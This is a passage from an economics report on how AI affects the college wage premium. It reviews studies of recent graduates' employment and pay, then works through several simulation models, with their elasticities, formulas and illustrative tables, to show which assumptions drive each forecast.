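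Evidence on new graduates is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent for graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings can be right because an average for all graduates can hide losses in a few subjects, and a computer-science graduate who takes a job in a shop does not count as unemployed.

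Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of their earnings and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours by 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, and only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached their pay. That share is much smaller than the fifth or quarter that researchers estimated for broadband and new colleges in Norway.

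The Danish result is strong evidence that using a chatbot had little effect on a worker's own pay in the first two years. It is weaker evidence about the whole market because comparing users with non-users misses any loss of pay that both groups share. Comparisons of firms with and without robots have the same problem. The Danish data also end before agents that can work alone for hours came into wide use.

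### Skill as seniority

Many of these studies describe junior workers as less skilled, whereas "unskilled" in the premium equation means without a degree. A junior lawyer and a senior partner are both graduates, so a change in their relative pay can leave the skill premium unchanged. Azar and colleagues found that exposure lowered starting pay by 7.5 per cent for junior positions and by 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones, with no significant change for senior ones. Exposure also lowered pay for junior staff over 40, so rank in the firm had an effect separate from age.

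Card and Lemieux's model shows how losses among young graduates affect everyone else. Suppose young people make up a tenth of graduate labour and AI takes over 10 per cent of their work. As with the displaced welders in the task model, the effect is like having 10 per cent more young graduates, or 1 per cent more graduates overall. If the elasticity between age groups is 5, the premium changes as follows:

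| σ | Young graduates' premium | Older graduates' premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −3.1% | −1.1% |
| 1.5 | −2.5% | −0.5% |
| 4 | −2.1% | −0.1% |

Young graduates lose 2 per cent relative to older ones in every row, so the gap between juniors and seniors reveals nothing about σ.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the value of experience has also changed. An additional year became worth 0.26 log points more for a worker with three years' experience but 0.12 log points less for one with 25, with the change turning negative at about 18 years. When these changes are added up year by year, senior workers still gained relative to new entrants, by about 2.8 log points for those with 18 years' experience and about 1.6 for those with 30. New entrants did worst, which is consistent with the payroll data.

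SmarterArticles also cites an analysis of job advertisements by the consultancy PwC, which found that jobs where AI raises the expertise required are growing twice as fast as those where it lowers it. Autor and Thompson found the opposite for earlier technologies, with employment growing in occupations that lost their expert tasks. If PwC's pattern holds, AI is not opening many skilled occupations to less qualified people, although the trials suggest it could.

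### Other explanations for the fall

AI accounts for an estimated 28 per cent of the fall in the premium, and even that share could have other causes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that the occupations most exposed to AI are also sensitive to general economic conditions. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) objects that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap among young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Higher rates may explain part of the early decline, but they are a poor explanation for the widening gap in 2025 and 2026.

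Competition for low-paid workers is a stronger rival explanation, because most of the fall in the premium came from rising pay among non-graduates. After the pandemic, restaurants, shops and warehouses had trouble filling jobs. Markus Academy's *Unexpected Compression* reports that David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, using data up to September 2022, found that wages grew fastest near the bottom and that young workers with a high-school education gained most. Those gains came before ChatGPT, but similar pressure may have continued afterwards. Automating graduates' tasks would also raise non-graduates' pay, so the rise alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

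The slowdown could also have begun with older technologies. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) presents a model of ageing technologies in which the premium starts to fall in the 2010s. *Degree wage premium in decline since 2010, finds study* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports Australian survey data showing a decline that began too early for generative AI to have started it. Neither the model nor the Australian decline easily explains a drop as sudden as the American one.

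The college premium can fall even while employers' demand for skill is rising. In Brazil, a growing proportion of graduates came from new, lower-ranked universities. After accounting for this, Guanziroli, Jou and Rache (2026), in *Why is the College Premium Falling*, found that returns to skill rose by 24 per cent over 16 years. They estimated skill-biased technical change at 3 per cent a year, whereas the uncorrected data suggested a slight decline. A similar change in the mix of graduates is unlikely to explain much of the fall in the American premium, because the graduate workforce changes slowly. If a tenth of graduates were new after four years, they would have to earn about 50 log points less than the people they replaced to lower the average by 5 log points.

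## Simulation models of AI and the skill premium

Pay records show only the effects of AI that firms have already adopted. To predict what more capable AI will do to the skill premium, economists build a model of production, choose its elasticities and calculate how wages change. Four such models give different results on whether AI will reduce inequality, and much of the difference comes from elasticities that nobody has yet estimated for AI.

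### Robots for unskilled work, AI for skilled work

Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, assume that robots mainly replace unskilled workers and AI mainly replaces skilled ones. Their production function first combines unskilled labour (U) with robots (R), and skilled labour (S) with AI (G). It then combines the two results with each other and with other capital (K). With the letters changed, it is

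XU = [b·U^((ν−1)/ν) + (1−b)·R^((ν−1)/ν)]^(ν/(ν−1))

XS = [c·S^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−c)·G^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Y = K^α·[a·XU^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·XS^((σ−1)/σ)]^((1−α)·σ/(σ−1))

ν is the elasticity of substitution between robots and unskilled workers, ε the one between AI and skilled workers, and σ the one between unskilled work (XU) and skilled work (XS). As long as machines earn only a small part of the income in each pair, this σ is close to the usual elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour.

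Suppose the amount of AI grows by 1 per cent. Skilled work, XS, then grows by κ per cent, where κ is AI's share of the joint income of AI and skilled workers. The relative price of skilled work falls by κ/σ per cent, but each skilled worker adds κ/ε per cent more to XS. As with equipment in Krusell and colleagues' model, the skill premium therefore changes by

κ·(1/ε − 1/σ)

AI lowers the skill premium when ε is greater than σ, meaning that AI substitutes for skilled workers more easily than unskilled workers do.

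The table shows an example in which ε is 3. The economy has 50 graduates and 100 non-graduates. At first, each graduate earns 1.80 times as much as a non-graduate, and AI accounts for 10 per cent of the combined income of AI and graduates. The amount of AI then grows tenfold. The example leaves out robots and other capital.

| σ | Skill premium | New wage ratio | Graduates' real wage | Non-graduates' real wage |
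|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −35% | 1.17 | −13% | +33% |
| 1.5 | −14% | 1.54 | +1% | +17% |
| 3 | none | 1.80 | +9% | +9% |
| 4 | +4% | 1.87 | +11% | +7% |

AI narrows the skill premium when σ is 1.5 and widens it when σ is 4. When σ is high, employers readily switch to skilled work as AI makes it cheaper, so the price of that work hardly falls and graduates keep most of the benefit of working with AI. Non-graduates gain in every row because AI never does their work in this model.

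If σ is about 1.5 over two years and about 4 over thirty, the same AI could narrow the premium at first and widen it later. But ε may also rise as firms reorganise work around AI, and if ε stays above σ, the premium will keep falling.

### How the calibration produces a forecast

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the condition with American data, mostly for 2019:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
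| σ | 1.5 | Within the range in earlier research |
| Robots and unskilled workers (ν) | 4 | Research on industrial robots |
| AI and skilled workers (ε) | 2 | Chosen to be lower than ν |
| Workers without and with a bachelor's degree | 98.3 and 58.4 million | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Stock of robots | $17.3 billion | Robot counts multiplied by projected prices |
| Other capital | $69 trillion | Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis |
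| Stock of AI | up to $34.6 billion | Hypothetical |
| Weights a, b and c | 0.67, 0.9 and 0.95 | Assumed |

Without AI, skilled workers earn 2.00 times as much as unskilled ones. The ratio falls to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as the stock of robots, 1.62 when the two are worth the same, and 1.52 when AI is worth twice as much.

This fall depends on σ being below 2, the value chosen for ε. If the ratio again starts at 2.00 and the other elasticities stay the same, the largest stock of AI leaves it at 2.00 when σ is 2 and raises it to about 3.02 when σ is 4. At that value, robots would no longer affect the premium either, because the elasticity of substitution between them and unskilled workers is also 4.

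The size of the fall also depends on the weights, which have no empirical basis. In this calibration, a stock of AI worth $8.65 billion, half the value of the robots, earns 39 per cent of the joint income of AI and skilled workers, although it amounts to only about $150 per skilled worker. If c were 0.995 instead of 0.95, the largest stock of AI would lower the ratio from 2.00 to only about 1.92. The condition comparing ε with σ holds whatever the weights are, but the figure of 1.52 has little value as a forecast.

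### Consumer demand and changing occupation

Cheaper work also leads customers to buy more of it, and workers who lose out can look for another occupation. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, include both responses in a model with nine occupations, from management to machine operation. Each occupation combines workers and machines, and three elasticities determine how AI changes its pay:

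- m is the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers within the occupation.
- ψ is the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of different occupations, which determines how much more customers buy when one output becomes cheaper.
- r measures how readily workers change occupation when relative pay changes.

For two occupations, n and o, with wages w and unit costs p, Carpena and Galle show that

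change in ln(wn/wo) = (m − ψ)/(m + r − 1) · change in ln(pn/po)

If AI makes bookkeeping cheaper, firms use fewer bookkeepers for each set of accounts, but customers order more accounts. Bookkeepers' relative pay falls when m is greater than ψ, because the first effect is then stronger, and rises when m is less than ψ. Bloom and colleagues make the same kind of comparison, with σ in place of ψ.

The next table shows how bookkeepers' relative pay changes when AI cuts the relative cost of bookkeeping by 10 per cent and ψ is 1.34. The two values of r are estimates for American workers who move between routine and non-routine occupations, one for those over 46 and one for those under 33. Each column assumes that everyone is as mobile as one of these age groups.

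| m | Low mobility (r = 1.4) | High mobility (r = 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +3.6% | +0.9% |
| 1.34 | none | none |
| 1.95 | −2.7% | −1.0% |
| 3 | −5.0% | −2.3% |

Mobility between occupations spreads the gains and losses but does not determine which occupations gain. When bookkeepers become sales staff, competition for jobs falls in bookkeeping and rises in sales.

Carpena and Galle estimated r from census data for 2000 to 2007, but the estimates are imprecise, especially for middle-aged workers. They took ψ from research on older equipment. No estimates of m exist for AI, so they assumed a range from 0.9 to 3, based mostly on older technologies. Within that range, they gave higher values to occupations in which people more often let Anthropic's chatbot Claude do a whole task rather than help with it. They based the productivity gain on a trial in which GPT-4 made management consultants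 25 per cent faster, and scaled that figure by each occupation's exposure to AI.

In the simulation, real wages rise in all nine occupations, by about 3.5 per cent for scientific technicians and 4.8 per cent for mechanics and transport workers. Once the model also allows for more jobs and longer hours, income rises by 9.3 per cent for high-school dropouts, 9.0 per cent for high-school graduates and 8.6 per cent for college graduates. If college graduates started with 1.80 times the income of high-school graduates, the ratio would fall only to 1.79.

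The effect is small because m averages 1.95, not far above ψ, and because many workers change occupation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so today's AI would probably have larger effects. But a larger increase in productivity alone would not change which occupations gain relative to others, since that depends on m and ψ.

### Tasks that become easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, distinguish three things AI can do to a task, such as assessing an insurance claim. Augmentation speeds up every clerk's assessments by the same percentage. Automation replaces the clerk with a machine for that task. Simplification lowers the skill a person needs to assess claims well.

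In their model, workers have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills, each measured on a seven-point scale. Workers are less productive when their skill is below what a task requires, and the loss grows with the square of the gap. A gap of one point reduces output by 4 per cent, and two points by 16 per cent. If AI lowers the verbal skill a task requires from 5 to 4, a worker with a skill of 3 produces about 14 per cent more, while a worker with a skill of 5 produces the same as before.

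Althoff and Reichardt estimated the effect of skills on pay using a survey that followed Americans from the age of 25 until 2022. To measure what AI can do, they asked language models to rate about 19,500 tasks under three scenarios for AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25 per cent of their time on average and most often lowers the required skill by one point. The table shows the effect on the 90–10 ratio, which divides the wage at the 90th percentile by the wage at the 10th.

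| AI progress | Tasks AI can do alone | Change in 90–10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 14% | −13% |
| Moderate | 22% | −24% |
| Rapid | 37% | −33% |

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent. Augmentation alone would raise them by 22 per cent and automation alone by 8 per cent. Simplification alone would lower them by 3 per cent, because people in this model learn by doing tasks slightly above their level and learn less from easier ones.

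Simplification nevertheless accounts for the whole fall in inequality, which would rise slightly without it. Within an occupation, simplification helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones. It also lets more people do well-paid jobs, which lowers the price of that work. Augmentation and automation affect most people in an occupation about equally, so they do little to narrow pay gaps within it. They could widen gaps between occupations if AI helped well-paid ones most. But Althoff and Reichardt set ψ at 1.57, and at that value productivity differences have only a weak effect on relative pay.

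These results assume that everyone adopts AI. In another version of the model, adopting it costs a firm 28 per cent of the output of the slowest learners and 22 per cent of the output of the fastest. Althoff and Reichardt inferred these costs from a 2024 survey of who used AI at work. With these costs included, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 per cent and average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent, so low earners gain largely at the expense of high earners. But some people may have avoided AI in 2024 because it was not yet good enough for their work, in which case the method overstates the cost of adoption.

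The 90–10 ratio covers all workers, so it can fall without any change in the gap between graduates and non-graduates. In this case the skill premium would probably fall too, because the returns to all five skills decline, most of all for verbal skills. Law and philosophy degrees lose value relative to engineering degrees.

Some evidence suggests that AI does simplify tasks. Less skilled workers gained the most in several trials of AI assistants. Althoff and Reichardt also found that job advertisements began to ask for less expertise after 2022 in the occupations where they predicted the most simplification. But simplification helps only if a person still does the task, and AI agents may do it alone.

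### Lower entry barriers

Simplification can reduce inequality within occupations even if nobody changes jobs. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) leaves out that effect and studies only differences between occupations. In its main model, a worker can enter an occupation only with enough expertise, measured in months of training. With AI's help, a paralegal might draft documents that used to require a lawyer.

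One simulation uses language-model ratings to estimate how far AI lowers each barrier to entering an occupation, then counts how many workers would newly qualify. The average occupation gains potential entrants equal to 11 per cent of the workforce, but the gain varies greatly even among occupations with similar exposure to AI. For example, AI can do about 30 per cent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. The teaching assistants' tasks that AI can do include demanding ones such as grading, so the number of people who qualify rises by nearly 30 per cent of the workforce. For engineers, AI mostly does easier tasks such as record keeping, and few people are close to having the expertise the job requires, so the number who qualify hardly changes.

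Lower barriers alone reduce the 90–10 ratio of occupational wages from 3.17 to about 2.90. Pay rises at the bottom as workers leave for better jobs, and falls in the upper middle as they arrive. It changes little at the very top, because few people come close to qualifying for those jobs. But AI also saves more time in well-paid occupations. This productivity effect alone raises the ratio to 3.88, and the two effects together raise it to 3.46. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore predict a 9 per cent rise in inequality between occupations, whereas Althoff and Reichardt predict a 24 per cent fall in overall wage inequality.

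One reason is that Hosseini and Lichtinger set ψ at 5. The table shows how this value affects lawyers' pay relative to cleaners' if AI makes lawyers 20 per cent more productive, brings 20 per cent more people into law, or does both.

| ψ | Lawyers 20% more productive | 20% more lawyers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | +4.7% | −12.7% | −8.6% |
| 1.57 | +6.8% | −11.0% | −4.9% |
| 2 | +9.5% | −8.7% | none |
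| 5 | +15.7% | −3.6% | +11.6% |

The higher ψ is, the more legal work customers buy as it becomes cheaper, so lawyers keep more of their productivity gain and new entrants lower their pay less. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's formula for a single occupation, the weight on productivity relative to entry is ψ − 1. Lowering ψ from 5 to 1.57 cuts this weight from 4 to 0.57, which could turn their predicted rise in inequality into a fall.

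They call 5 a standard value for ψ, but the other two occupation models use studies of older equipment that give much lower values. They also cite estimates of 1.4 to 2 for skilled and unskilled labour, which are not directly comparable because ψ applies to the outputs of occupations.

In a second version of the model, workers have to retrain for a specific occupation before entering it, and AI shortens the average retraining from 1.15 to 0.89 years. If productivity stays the same, inequality between occupations, measured by the variance of log wages, falls by about 9 per cent. Half of this fall happens within five years and 80 per cent within nine.

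### What would reverse each prediction

None of the three occupation models sets σ between graduates and non-graduates directly. As in the task model, σ results from other choices, here mainly ψ and how easily workers change occupation. An economist who believes that σ is high therefore has to decide whether customers or workers respond more strongly. A strong response from customers (a high ψ) helps the occupations whose productivity AI raises most, whereas a strong response from workers (high mobility) spreads the gains more evenly.

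| Model | Prediction | Main inputs from data | Main inputs assumed or rated by AI | What would reverse the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Skill premium falls | Numbers of workers, value of robots | ε, the amount of AI, weights | σ above ε |
| Carpena and Galle | Gap between education groups narrows slightly | Worker mobility, speed gain in one trial | m for each occupation | m below ψ in the occupations most exposed to AI |
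| Althoff and Reichardt | 90–10 ratio falls | Workers' skills, pay and careers | What AI can do to each task | No simplification |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | 90–10 ratio between occupations rises | Pay and employment by occupation | ψ, expertise each task needs with AI | Probably a ψ near 1.5 |

Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model also leaves out displacement, in which firms buy AI instead of hiring people for a task. When they added displacement, it could raise or lower inequality, depending on the price of AI and how easily AI replaces labour.

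### If machines can do nearly all the work of both groups

All these models assume that people keep a large part of their work. If machines instead took over 90 per cent of graduates' tasks and 80 per cent of non-graduates', graduates would keep half as large a proportion of their work as non-graduates. In the task model, the premium depends on how much work each group has left, so a wage ratio of 1.80 would fall to about 1.13 with a σ of 1.5 and to about 1.51 with a σ of 4. If machines took the same proportion of both groups' work, the ratio would stay at 1.80 whatever the value of σ. When little work remains, small errors in predicting which tasks people keep can therefore affect the premium as much as σ does.

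σ drops out altogether if machines can do everything that both groups do and firms can buy as many as they want at a constant cost. If AI can do a graduate's work for $36 an hour and a robot can do a non-graduate's for $20, no employer will pay people more than that for the same work, and the wage ratio is 1.80. If the cost of AI falls to $18, the ratio falls to 0.90 and graduates earn less than non-graduates. Sending more people to college would not change it.

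Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, classify workers by role instead of education and obtain a similar result when AI can fully replace only one group. AI can do the work of the first group, which includes translators and routine programmers. The second group builds AI, and the third includes nurses and managers, whose work AI neither replaces nor requires. While firms are replacing the first group, the ratio of AI builders' pay to that group's pay depends on AI's productivity, not on the size of either group.

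As AI improves, the real wages of the workers it replaces fall, even though the economy grows. AI builders' pay grows faster than GDP, and the remaining group's pay grows at the same rate as GDP. If one company controls AI and charges more for it, firms replace fewer workers, and the pay of the group being replaced falls less.

In the competitive version of this model, all income goes to workers, because AI is made entirely by human labour. If machines could also build AI, workers would no longer receive all income. A growing share could go to the owners of machines, or of scarce inputs such as energy and land, and the wage gap between graduates and non-graduates would be a poor measure of overall inequality.
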